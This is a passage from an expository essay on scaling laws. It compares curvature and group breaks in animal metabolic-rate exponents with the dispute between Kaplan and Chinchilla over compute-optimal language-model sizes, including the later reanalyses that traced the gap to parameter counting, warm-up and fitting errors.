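In the 2025 review, Clarke accepts that mammals show curvature but finds it mainly below 150 grams, close to the median size of a mammal. Above 150 grams the relation is effectively straight, with an exponent of about 0.76. Smaller species have higher metabolic rates than that line predicts, possibly because very small mammals lose heat so quickly that they need extra energy to stay warm.

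This differs from a quadratic, in which the exponent keeps rising at every size. Painter's size classes can't distinguish between the two, because the intervals for the middle and largest classes overlap. The choice makes little difference when describing the measured animals but a large difference when predicting whales. Starting from the quadratic's value at 70 kilograms and continuing with a constant exponent of 0.76 gives about 18,000 watts at 100 tonnes, a quarter of what the quadratic gives.

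Clarke also reports no evidence of curvature in birds, reptiles or fish. If these groups do lack curvature, features common to all vertebrates, such as a branching system of blood vessels, cannot fully explain the curvature in mammals. But a bend as slight as the one in mammals would be harder to detect in groups that cover a narrower range of sizes, such as birds. *Metabolic rate, sleep duration, and body temperature* compiles 1,000 bird species, and outside the group that contains the ostrich, none weighs more than about 23 kilograms. The 817 mammals in the same compilation weigh up to four tonnes.

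The most direct challenge to curvature in mammals is *Mass, phylogeny, and temperature are sufficient to explain differences in metabolic scaling* (Griebeler and Werner, 2016). It compared straight lines and quadratics for 519 species using AICc, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with additional parameters, so lower is better. The quadratic scored better when ancestry was ignored. When the analysis allowed for both ancestry and body temperature, the straight line's score was 33 points lower, a difference that would normally be decisive.

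That margin is suspiciously large. A straight line is a quadratic whose squared term is zero, so the best quadratic should never fit worse than the best line, and the penalty for the extra parameter is only about 2 points. Most likely, the software failed to find the best quadratic. It did not converge for several of the other groups in the study. The 519 species also include no whales or elephants, because the researchers lacked either their body temperatures or their positions in the evolutionary tree.

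The bend at the upper end could also come from mixing land and sea mammals. Water carries heat away faster than air, which may allow aquatic mammals to have higher metabolic rates, and many of the largest mammals are aquatic. Hudson and colleagues thought this explained the curvature in their field data better than a general rise in the exponent. *Allometric scaling of metabolic rate and cardiorespiratory variables* (He, De Ruiter and colleagues, 2023) fitted separate lines to 43 terrestrial and 20 aquatic species, all of at least 10 kilograms. The exponents for basal metabolic rate were 0.83 on land and 0.66 in water. Aquatic species had higher rates than terrestrial ones below 100 kilograms but not above, so in these data living in water does not raise the upper end of the curve.

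In *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems*, Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) still describe both the physical basis and the statistical validity of Kleiber's law as contested.

### Two fits inside and outside the data

For a 70-kilogram mammal, x is 4.845. The quadratic gives log₁₀ B = −1.508 + 2.616 + 0.756 = 1.864, or about 73 watts. Kleiber's law, B = 3.4·M^0.75 with B in watts and M in kilograms, gives about 82 watts. The quadratic's estimate is 11 per cent lower, which is much less than the usual difference between species of the same mass.

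For a 100-tonne mammal, x is 8. The quadratic gives −1.508 + 4.320 + 2.061 = 4.873, or about 75,000 watts, while Kleiber's law gives about 19,000. This comparison lies far outside the data. Kleiber's heaviest animal weighed 679 kilograms, and the orca and the elephant weighed a few tonnes. The upper exponent of 0.87 in the temperature-corrected fit corresponds to a mass of roughly 450 kilograms, and a 100-tonne whale is more than 200 times heavier.

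Two other published fits show how much predictions depend on the choice of formula. *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* (Ballesteros, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) proposes that metabolic rate is the sum of a part proportional to mass, for the work cells do, and a part proportional to M^(2/3), for heat lost through the body's surface. The other fit is the line He and colleagues fitted to aquatic mammals alone. The table gives predicted metabolic rates in watts, calculated from the published coefficients.

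| Formula | 70 kg | 4 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiber's law | 82 | 1,700 | 19,000 |
| Quadratic (Kolokotrones and colleagues) | 73 | 2,900 | 75,000 |
| Sum of two terms (Ballesteros and colleagues) | 68 | 2,300 | 49,000 |
| Line for aquatic mammals (He and colleagues) | 88 | 1,300 | 11,000 |

The highest prediction is 1.3 times the lowest at 70 kilograms, a little over twice the lowest at four tonnes, and seven times the lowest at 100 tonnes. Requiring a good fit to the existing data does little to narrow this range. Ballesteros and colleagues fitted their formula to the same McNab compilation and reported AIC scores (a close relative of AICc) of −1264 for the sum and −1271 for the quadratic, against −1220 for a single power law. Both curved formulas fit clearly better than the single power law and nearly as well as each other, yet at 100 tonnes one predicts a value 50 per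 cent higher than the other.

### A limit on body size

Kolokotrones and colleagues extrapolated their curve and estimated that, if the local exponent keeps rising, it reaches 1 at around 100 tonnes. Above that mass, a 10 per cent increase in mass requires more than a 10 per cent increase in energy. The blue whale, the largest animal known to have lived, is about that size, and the researchers suggested that metabolic scaling might set the maximum size of animals.

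They hedged the suggestion, writing that the endless rise in the exponent might be due to "the paucity of data for large animals". They also noted that the exponent levels off in models based on blood vessel networks, so metabolism would not limit size without a further assumption.

The published coefficients are further reason for caution. The exponent reaches 1 at about 75 tonnes in the temperature-corrected fit, which is reasonably close to 100, but at about 14 tonnes in the fit to all 636 species, and several species of whale are much heavier than that. The statistical uncertainty is larger still. If we hold the temperature-corrected exponent for a 400-gram mammal at its fitted value of 0.69 and change the coefficient of the squared term by two standard errors in either direction, the supposed limit ranges from about 2.5 tonnes, less than an elephant, to more than 100,000 tonnes. The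 match with the blue whale is therefore weak evidence.

It is also unclear why an exponent of 1 should limit how large animals can get. It marks the mass at which energy use per kilogram stops falling, but that alone would not make an animal unable to feed itself. Even on the 636-species curve, a 100-tonne mammal would use about 0.75 watts per kilogram, versus about 1.05 for a 70-kilogram one.

The limit also depends on the choice of a quadratic. Kolokotrones and colleagues justified that choice by noting that a power series can represent any smooth function, and that the squared term is the next one after the straight line. This is a good argument for using a quadratic to describe a gentle bend near the middle of the data, but not for relying on it far from there, where the omitted terms may be the largest. Two other formulas imply no maximum size. In Painter's formula, which fitted White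 and Seymour's species almost exactly as well as a quadratic did, the exponent never exceeds 0.86. In the formula of Ballesteros and colleagues, it approaches 1 but never passes it.

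## Range and measurement in language-model scaling

Language-model researchers have also disagreed about an exponent, the one relating the compute-optimal number of parameters to compute, C. Kaplan and colleagues found that the optimal number grows as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that it grows as about C^0.50. With 1,000 times as much compute, an exponent of 0.73 makes the optimal model about 155 times larger and trains it on 6.5 times as many tokens, whereas an exponent of 0.50 increases both model size and data about 32 times. As with mammals, much of the disagreement came from which sizes the researchers sampled and how they measured them.

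### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more compute should use most of it to make their models larger, and developers followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens each, fewer than two per parameter.

These models were far outside the range fitted in the 2020 study, whose largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. The study's formula gives that size as optimal for about 10^20 training operations. Gopher's training took 5.76 × 10^23, more than 5,000 times as many. Extrapolated to that amount, the formula gives an optimal size of roughly 800 billion parameters.

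Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent in three ways. Taking the lowest loss at each level of compute across all their training curves gave 0.50. Finding the best model size for each of nine fixed compute budgets gave 0.49. Fitting the formula L(N,D) gave 0.46. For Gopher's budget, these methods put the best size between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers then trained Chinchilla on about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0.

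That result confirmed that Gopher was too large for its budget. It did not test the exponent directly, because estimating a slope requires models at more than one level of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had no other comparable runs at that scale.

Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their laws must eventually fail. In their compute formula, loss falls as C^−0.050. But if tokens grow only as C^0.26, then under their data formula loss can fall no faster than about C^−0.03. At large enough compute, the compute formula therefore predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. The two predictions cross at about 9 × 10^23 operations, an estimate the researchers thought could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Gopher and Chinchilla were each trained with nearly that much compute.

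Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 result partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually lower, or decay, this rate gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, so a run that stopped early had barely begun its decay and its loss was higher than it needed to be. Hoffmann's team also pointed to the range of model sizes. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million, and Hoffmann's team saw slight curvature between those sizes. Later work supported the point about range but not the one about decay.

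### Embedding parameters

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the difference to how the two teams defined model size. Hoffmann's team counted all parameters, while Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, which form a table with a list of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary. Kaplan's team excluded them because models of different depths then fell on a single trend.

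The omission matters most for small models. In networks of fixed proportions, embedding parameters grow in proportion to the network's width, while the other parameters grow as the cube of the width. If N is the number of non-embedding parameters, the total is therefore

N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3)

Pearce and Song fitted this relation to the Chinchilla model sizes and got ω = 47,491. When they also fitted the exponent, they got 0.34, close to one-third.

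They then substituted this total into the Chinchilla loss formula and found the N that minimizes loss for each amount of non-embedding compute. The resulting relation between N and compute is not a power law, even though the relation between total parameters and total compute is. They used both the original Chinchilla constants and a corrected set from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). The table gives values calculated from Pearce and Song's equations with the corrected set.

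| Non-embedding parameters | Embedding share of total | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99% | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 |
| 2 million | 75% | 0.98 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

To imitate the 2020 study, Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted a straight line to the best results on logarithmic axes. The slope was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Pearce and Song call these exponents "local" because they apply only to that range. Each exponent averages a slope that changes a great deal, and neither describes the billion-parameter models that developers wanted to build.

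The same procedure nearly reconciles the two studies' exponents for loss. Kaplan's team fitted total loss with an exponent of 0.057 and no term for irreducible loss. In the Chinchilla formula, the excess over the irreducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.155 or 0.178, depending on which constants are used. Simulated losses under Kaplan's conditions gave an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069.

Pearce and Song also trained five small models, ranging from 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters including embeddings. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. It stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 when they changed the learning-rate decay, but rose to 0.58 when every model used the same untuned learning rate. These results support their explanation, but the model sizes span less than one order of magnitude, and by their formula embeddings make up more than four-fifths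 of the parameters in models this small.

### Training settings that did not suit small models

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result at roughly its original scale, then removed the suspected errors one at a time. They analysed more than 900 training runs of models with 5 to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text.

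| Correction, added to those above it | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| None (Kaplan's settings) | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the decay to each run's length | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

A network's last layer calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understates the total by about 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest.

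During warm-up, the initial period of training, the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. For the smallest models, that was at least as long as the optimal training run, so they needed extra tokens to get past it. Small budgets therefore appeared to need more data and fewer parameters than they did, which made the fitted line steeper. The 72-hour fast for large herbivores may have had a similar effect. In both cases, one protocol suited some sizes better than others, so the measurement error varied with size and changed the slope.

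The batch size is the number of tokens processed before each parameter update. Kaplan's team used 524,288 for most runs, which left small models with only a few hundred updates. They noticed this problem and corrected for it mathematically, which is why they reported an exponent of 0.73 rather than the 0.88 in their uncorrected data.

Matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent by only about 0.03, and the final version reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate. Hoffmann's explanation therefore accounts for little of the gap. Decay reduces the loss but has little effect on the best split of compute between parameters and tokens.

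R² would not have revealed any of these errors. It was at least 0.993 at every stage, and on OpenWebText2 it was 0.998 for both the fit that gave an exponent of 0.864 and the one that gave 0.518.

Porian's team then extrapolated their corrected law from a maximum of 2.6 × 10^19 operations to Chinchilla's compute, about 23,000 times more, and predicted a model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's. The agreement is impressive, but Hoffmann's team had also chosen Chinchilla's size by extrapolation, so it doesn't show that either law matches a measured optimum.

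### Where the two explanations differ

Both papers support an exponent near 0.50. They also agree that leaving out the parameters or compute tied to the vocabulary inflated Kaplan's exponent, that tuning the learning rate matters, and that learning-rate decay does not explain the gap.

Pearce and Song disagree with Porian and colleagues about how much the omission explains. In Pearce and Song's simulation, the omission alone produces an exponent of 0.74 or more. In the Porian team's experiments, counting the last layer closes less than half of the gap. The results differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, and Porian's team the unadjusted 0.88. But when Porian's team reproduced the adjusted value, they got 0.717 by combining tuned settings with both the missing last layer and the long warm-up, which suggests that the warm-up contributed to the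 adjusted value too.

The effect of the omission also depends on the range of sizes, and the simulation started from far smaller models than the experiments. Porian's account is better evidence about what happened in the 2020 study because its training runs used roughly as much compute as that study, about 1,000 times as much as Pearce and Song's. Pearce and Song show mathematically why the omission stops mattering in large models. Porian's team expect the other distortions to fade with scale as well, because a fixed warm-up eventually becomes short relative to the run and large models are less sensitive to their settings. A line fitted to larger models would therefore have had a slope closer to 0.50 even with Kaplan's methods.

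### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

The Chinchilla study also had problems. Its third method, the formula fit, implied an optimal ratio of about 70 at Chinchilla's scale, but the model was trained with 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team also reported an extremely narrow interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent relating optimal model size to compute.

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of the training runs from a published figure, reading model size and compute from the positions of the points and loss from their colours. They set aside five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest:

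| | E | A | B | α | β | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.693 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.454 |
| Refit | 1.817 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.513 |

The refit agrees with the other two methods and with 20 tokens per parameter. Its 80 per cent confidence interval for the exponent is about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times wider than the original. An interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the study probably had fewer than 500. One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed the cause. The fitting program had averaged the errors instead of summing them, so it stopped before reaching the best values. The paper also rounded β from 0.285 to 0.28, which overstated the data penalty by about 13 per cent for a typical run.

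The two sets of constants predict similar losses for Chinchilla, 1.94 with the rounded originals and 1.97 with the refit. But limited model size and data account for 0.25 of that loss under the original constants and only 0.16 under the refit, so the two give quite different estimates of how much further loss can fall.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later perturbed the original analysis in various ways and concluded that its practical guidance remains valid. Even so, the best allocation at larger scales is uncertain. For 10^26 operations, the refit is compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, a threefold range in model size.

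One reason is that loss changes little near the optimum. According to the refit, a model with twice the optimal number of parameters and half the optimal number of tokens has an excess loss only 3 per cent higher. At Chinchilla's scale, this difference is about 0.005 out of a total loss of 1.97. Small errors in measured or predicted loss can therefore move the estimated optimum a long way. Moderate mistakes in allocation also raise training loss only slightly.

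The choice of formula adds to the uncertainty. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula is off by several per cent when a model is trained on unusually many or few tokens for its size. They raised the sum of the formula's two penalties to a fitted power before adding E. On one set of 404 runs, this cut the average error for larger held-out models from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent. Both formulas predict loss well, but at the compute of the largest current models, their optimal numbers of tokens per parameter differ by up to a factor of 100, equivalent to a tenfold difference in model size. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines such disagreement between good fits.

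### Drift in the allocation exponent

All these analyses assume that a single exponent describes how optimal model size grows with compute at every budget. Hoffmann's team already had reason to doubt this, because their estimates of optimal size curved downwards at high compute. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) derives conditions under which the exponent changes.

In the Chinchilla formula, the allocation exponent for parameters is β/(α+β), which is constant because each penalty is a single power law. Suppose the training data mix web text and computer code, and the penalties for the two shrink at different rates as data grow. The penalty that shrinks faster soon becomes negligible, so the local value of β falls towards that of the slower one. If α is 0.35 and β falls from 0.45 to 0.30, the allocation exponent falls from 0.56 to 0.46, and a growing share of additional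 compute should go to data. If the model-size penalty has several terms instead, α falls and the allocation exponent rises.

Zhao and Ren give the rate of drift exactly. Writing η for the allocation exponent, they show that

d ln[η/(1−η)] / d ln C = η·Var(α)/mean(α) − (1−η)·Var(β)/mean(β)

The means and variances are taken over the terms in each penalty, with each term weighted by its contribution to the current rate of improvement. If each penalty has only one term, both variances are zero and the exponent is constant. The mathematics resembles Painter's formula for mammals, a sum of two power laws whose local exponent also changes.

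The apparent exponent can also differ from the true one if researchers tune the learning rate and similar settings at one scale and then keep them fixed. It will be too high if the best settings depend more strongly on the amount of data than on model size. An observed change in the exponent may therefore be real drift or the effect of settings that suit some runs better than others.

Zhao and Ren re-analysed the 245 recovered Chinchilla runs. They fitted scaling curves to the models with up to 4 billion parameters and tested the fits on larger ones. The last column gives the average error for the 23 larger models with a loss of 3.15 or less.

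| Runs in the fit | Exponent | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters (221 runs) | 0.671 | 1.92% |
| Same, without losses above 3.15 (205 runs) | 0.557 | 1.34% |
| Same 205 runs, quadratic in the logarithms | 0.529 | 0.79% |
| All sizes, without losses above 3.15 (228 runs) | 0.484 | none held out |

For 1,000 times more compute, the highest of these exponents implies a model about 103 times larger, and the lowest a model about 28 times larger. The result therefore depends on the choice of data and method at least as much as it did for mammals. Zhao and Ren report 90 per cent intervals at most about 0.02 wide for each exponent, but these reflect only errors in reading the published figure.

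The table is weak evidence for drift in particular. The largest fall, from 0.671 to 0.557, comes from removing 16 high-loss runs, not from moving to larger budgets. The quadratic fit cannot show drift either, because its curved loss surface still gives a constant allocation exponent. The fall from 0.557 to 0.484 after adding 23 larger models is more suggestive, and it is in the same direction as the bend Hoffmann's team saw. However, the recovered data do not include each run's learning-rate schedule, so it is impossible to distinguish real drift from the effect of unsuitable settings in the smaller runs.

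Zhao and Ren also tested how well different formulas extrapolate loss, using Pythia, a family of eight language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted each formula to the five smallest models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and predicted the loss of the three largest. A pure power law had an average error of 22 per cent, and its predicted loss at 12 billion parameters was 0.50 too low. Adding a term for irreducible loss reduced the error to 5.9 per cent. A more flexible five-parameter formula fitted the small models best but had an error of 33 per cent on the large ones. For models trained on data with duplicate texts removed, the errors were 22, 10 and 23 per cent respectively. The five sizes cover only 1.3 orders of magnitude, too little to determine the extra terms, so the flexible formula fitted noise.

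### Comparison with curvature in mammals

In both fields, fitting a straight line to curved data gave an exponent that depended on the sizes in the sample. The local exponent rises with size in mammals, but in Pearce and Song's reconstruction it falls once models have more than about 2 million non-embedding parameters. Samples dominated by small mammals therefore give exponents that are too low for large mammals, while Kaplan's sample, which contained many small models, gave an exponent that was too high for large models.

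The language-model data come from controlled runs, which makes the causes of curvature much easier to find. Porian's team could change the warm-up, retrain the models and see how far the exponent moved. Biologists cannot alter one trait of a mammal and measure its metabolism again, so they have to compare species that differ in diet, habitat and ancestry, and argue about which adjustments are fair. Training runs also scatter much less than species do, and the Chinchilla formula typically predicts loss within a few per cent. Part of the curvature in language models disappears when researchers count all the parameters, but no similar change of definition is known to straighten the mammal data.

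Kaplan's team kept the warm-up and batch size the same so that runs would differ mainly in model size. This did not prevent error, because the best values of both settings depend on model size.

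## Breaks between groups of organisms

A curve can describe an exponent that changes gradually with size. It gives no help if the relation changes abruptly beyond the measured sizes, or if it differs for another kind of organism. Breaks of this kind can take three forms:

- A change of exponent along one line. Metabolic rate might rise in proportion to mass up to one gram and as its three-quarters power above that, with no jump where the two pieces meet.
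- Separate lines for separate groups. Two kinds of organism can have different metabolic rates at the same mass, whether or not their exponents differ. A new training method could likewise put language models on a different line.
- A reversal of direction. The quantity rises with size up to some point and then falls.

### Bacteria, protists and animals

In 2010 John DeLong, Jordan Okie and colleagues challenged biologists' long-held view that Kleiber's law covers all organisms, down to bacteria. Their study is also a chapter of Okie (2011), *Allometric scaling and metabolic ecology of microorganisms and major evolutionary transitions*. They compiled metabolic rates for prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus, here bacteria), protists (single-celled organisms with a nucleus) and small aquatic animals. The organisms' masses span about 16 orders of magnitude. The team analysed active, fed organisms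 separately from inactive or starved ones and adjusted all the rates to 20°C.

| Group | Exponent | Active sample | Inactive sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes | 1.7–2.0 | 44 | 121 |
| Protists | 1.0–1.1 | 51 | 52 |
| Small aquatic animals | 0.76–0.79 | 71 | 15 |

With these exponents, a tenfold increase in mass multiplies metabolic rate by 50 to 100 in prokaryotes, 10 to 13 in protists and about six in animals.

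DeLong's team proposed that each new body plan removed one limit on energy use and introduced another. Cells run mostly on a molecule called ATP, which they make with enzymes embedded in membranes. Larger prokaryotes have more genes, and so more kinds of enzyme, which may let them get more energy from their food. But their ATP-making enzymes sit in the membrane around the cell, whose area grows more slowly than the cell's volume, so surface area eventually limits them. Protists make ATP in internal structures called mitochondria, and a cell twice as large can hold twice as many. Very large protists, however, have too little outer surface to absorb food and oxygen for all their mitochondria. Animals avoid that problem by having many small cells, but a large body needs a network of vessels to supply them. The team thought these networks bring the exponent down to about three-quarters.

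The evidence for these hypotheses is uneven. Mitochondrial volume rises in proportion to cell volume in yeast and in one alga. The team's growth data fit less well. If metabolism fuels growth and protists' metabolism is proportional to their mass, their maximum rate of population growth should not depend on size. In the data, it fell as mass to the power −0.26, though the mismatch was not statistically significant.

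In prokaryotes, by contrast, the growth rate rose with size (exponent 0.73). Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, found the same reversal in data from nearly 1,000 species. Among organisms that feed on organic matter, maximum growth rate rises with size in bacteria and falls with size in eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). This supports a break between the two groups and doesn't depend on measurements of metabolic rate.

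### How well the bacterial exponent is known

The exponent for prokaryotes is the least secure of the three. DeLong's team took the bacterial data from compilations by Anastassia Makarieva and colleagues, and Makarieva later objected to how the team had used them. Makarieva, Nefiodov and Li explain in *Life's Energy and Information* (2020) that researchers usually measure the metabolic rate of a mass of bacteria rather than a single cell, without measuring cell size at the same time. The compilers therefore had to take cell sizes from other sources, and often calculated a cell's mass from its length. Bacteria also change size with their nutrition, so the cells in the metabolic experiment may have differed in size from those recorded. Errors in cell size do not affect the measured rate per gram, but they can badly distort how that rate appears to vary with cell size. DeLong's team did not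 estimate the error, and Makarieva and colleagues conclude that the differences in exponent between the groups are not statistically significant.

A cell's metabolic rate is its rate per gram multiplied by its mass, so an error in mass changes mass and metabolic rate by the same factor. In an ordinary regression, random errors of this kind pull the fitted exponent towards 1, so they would not by themselves produce an exponent of 1.7. But DeLong's team used reduced major axis regression, which steepens the slope, so scattered data give an exponent above 1 even if metabolic rate is exactly proportional to mass. Systematic errors could move the exponent in either direction.

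Other fits give much lower exponents. Clarke reports 1.28 for 165 prokaryotes and 1.00 for 103 protists. He probably used the same data as the 2010 study, because his counts equal the sums of its active and inactive samples. Ilker and colleagues get 1.11 for prokaryotes and 0.86 for single-celled eukaryotes from a larger compilation. In their prokaryotes, cell mass explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in metabolic rate per gram, and they warn against interpreting the difference between 1.11 and 1.

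Estimates of the exponent from overlapping data therefore range from 1.11 to 2.0. If cell mass increases a thousandfold, metabolic rate rises by a factor of about 2,000 under the lowest estimate and a million under the highest. The evidence that bacteria do not follow a three-quarters law is much stronger than the evidence for any particular exponent above 1.

### One slope for several groups

An earlier analysis by the same team shows how easily pooling groups can hide a break between them. In *Energetics, shifting constraints, and the evolution of eukaryotes*, DeLong, Okie and Moses (2009) fitted one line to all their single-celled organisms and got an exponent of 0.99 (R² = 0.94). Separate fits gave exponents of 1.79 for the prokaryotes and 0.92 for the eukaryotes. The pooled exponent, which is close to simple proportionality, describes neither group well.

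Pooling groups can mislead even when they all have the same exponent. In an invented example, metabolic rate is M^0.75 in group A and 10·M^0.75 in group B.

| Group | Mass | Metabolic rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| A | 10 | 5.6 |
| A | 100 | 32 |
| B | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 100,000 | 56,000 |
| B | 1,000,000 | 320,000 |

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all six points has a slope of 0.96 and an R² of 0.99. This slope is steeper than either group's because the heavier group also lies on a higher line. From the lightest to the heaviest member of group B, the pooled slope predicts an 85-fold rise in metabolic rate, but the true rise is 32-fold. Extending group A's line to group B gives the right slope but rates that are ten times too low.

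Real organisms show much the same pattern. *Linking scaling laws across eukaryotes* (Hatton, Dobson and colleagues, 2019) reports that metabolic rate scales with body mass with an exponent of 0.96 across 20 orders of magnitude of mass, although the exponent is near three-quarters within some major groups. The fitted lines for different groups have different intercepts, and adjusting for temperature only partly removes the differences. *The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components* (Hoehler, Mankel and colleagues, 2023) includes prokaryotes and reports an exponent of 0.95 for 2,912 species spanning about 22 orders of magnitude. It contrasts this with published exponents of 0.73 for mammals, 0.67 to 0.74 for birds, 0.86 for fish and 0.66 for insects.

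Which slope to use depends on the question. The pooled slope reflects the fact that metabolic rate per gram varies surprisingly little across life. According to *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law*, average rates per gram for diverse groups differ by less than a factor of 100 across about 14 orders of magnitude in average body mass. Under a single three-quarters law, they would differ by a factor of about 3,000.

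The pooled slope is badly wrong for comparing one mammal with another. Hoehler and colleagues describe a hundredfold fall in metabolic rate per gram from the pygmy shrew to the blue whale, whereas an exponent of 0.95 implies a fall of less than threefold. Ilker and colleagues, who use much of the same data, note that nobody has measured the basal rate of any whale heavier than an orca, and that the values for larger whales, including the blue whale, are extrapolated from smaller species.

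The breaks differ from one quantity to another. Hatton and colleagues also compiled maximum growth, the most new body mass an organism can produce in a year, and found an exponent of 0.74 across all eukaryotes, close to the value within many groups. They therefore suggested that metabolism adjusts to the needs of growth rather than limiting it. Population density has an exponent near −0.75 within some groups and −0.95 across all of them, close to the exponents for metabolism but with the opposite sign. When they multiplied density by metabolic rate, the breaks largely cancelled, and a population's energy use per square metre showed no trend with body size.

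The growth law holds from protists to whales, but extending it down to the bacteria that Lynch's team studied would get the direction of the trend wrong. The law's exponent of 0.74 for growth in grams a year means that growth per gram falls as size increases, while in those bacteria it rises.

### Differences among animals

Scaling also differs among animals. Clarke fitted data for vertebrate classes, adjusting the resting metabolic rates for body temperature and leaving out mammals below 150 grams because their scaling is curved. The field metabolic rates are averages for animals living in the wild.

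| Class | Resting exponent | Species | Field exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals above 150 g | 0.75 | 279 | 0.82 |
| Birds | 0.64 | 83 | 0.66 |
| Reptiles | 0.76 | 155 | 0.89 |
| Fish | 0.83 | 69 | no data |

The resting exponents for birds and fish differ by more than sampling error can explain. Mammals and reptiles have nearly the same resting exponent but different levels, so their scaling lines are almost parallel. Reptiles in the wild have a much higher exponent than reptiles at rest, so even within one class, the exponent for one kind of metabolic rate can't be used for another.

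The low figure for birds may itself come partly from pooling, because a single line fitted to perching birds and other birds together is flatter than the line for either group. Even within one class, organisms may not all follow a single law. *Metabolic Scaling in Birds and Mammals* likewise concludes that no single design principle governs metabolic scaling in all vertebrates.

Among invertebrates, the clearest division is between animals with and without a circulatory system. For animals without one, Clarke gives exponents of 0.92 for sponges and cnidarians (the group that includes jellyfish and corals) and 0.97 for comb jellies. These animals have two layers of cells, which exchange oxygen and nutrients directly with the water, and mostly inert material between them, so a larger animal does not need to carry supplies to cells deep inside its body. Most groups with a circulatory system,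 such as bivalves, starfish and their relatives, and squid and octopuses, have exponents between about 0.6 and 0.8.

The near-proportional exponents come from only 24 species, and planarians, a kind of flatworm, are a conspicuous exception. They also lack a circulatory system, but the two species studied have exponents of 0.72 and 0.75. Planarians have a third layer of cells and distribute nutrients through a highly branched gut, so the need to move supplies around the body may matter more than the presence of blood vessels. The exponents for some groups also depend heavily on which compilation is used. Clarke reports 0.82 for 391 insect species, while Hoehler's team cite 0.66.

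### Breaks within a single species

Each planarian exponent comes from comparing individuals of one species. This avoids differences in ancestry, but adults of most species vary too little in size to reveal a power law. One of the two planarians, *Schmidtea mediterranea*, is unusual because it grows when fed and shrinks when starved, ranging from about 0.5 to 20 millimetres in length. Ilker and colleagues report that its metabolic rate follows a single power law, with an exponent close to three-quarters, over three orders of magnitude in mass. This scaling is known to arise because larger worms store more energy reserves in each cell, which raises mass per cell while metabolic rate per cell stays about the same.

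The tobacco hornworm, a caterpillar, grows through five stages separated by moults, and its mass increases about ten-thousandfold. Each stage seems to have its own line relating metabolic rate to mass, and metabolic rate appears to jump at a moult while mass stays the same. If so, the hornworm crosses several breaks in one lifetime. But each stage covers only about a factor of ten in mass, and the measurements scatter widely. Researchers still disagree about whether there are several lines or one, with an exponent of about 0.9.

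### A relation that reverses

Running speed rises with body mass among small animals, but the largest animals are not the fastest. According to Live Science's *Why the Biggest Animals Aren't the Fastest*, the ecologist Myriam Hirt found that standard methods for estimating top speed from body size gave 600 kilometres an hour for an elephant, while elephants actually reach about 34.

In 2017 Hirt and colleagues compiled top speeds for 474 running, flying and swimming species, from 30 micrograms to about 100 tonnes. They fitted this formula:

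v = a·M^b·(1 − e^(−h·M^i))

The first part, a·M^b, is a power law for the speed an animal could reach with unlimited time to accelerate. The part in brackets is the fraction of that speed the animal reaches before it runs out of quickly available energy. For running animals, a is 26 and b is 0.26, with speed in kilometres an hour and mass in kilograms. The power law alone would give a four-tonne elephant a top speed of about 225 kilometres an hour. The fitted i is −0.6, so the fraction shrinks as mass increases. The local exponent falls from 0.26 in small runners towards −0.34 in very large ones, reaching zero at the mass where speed peaks.

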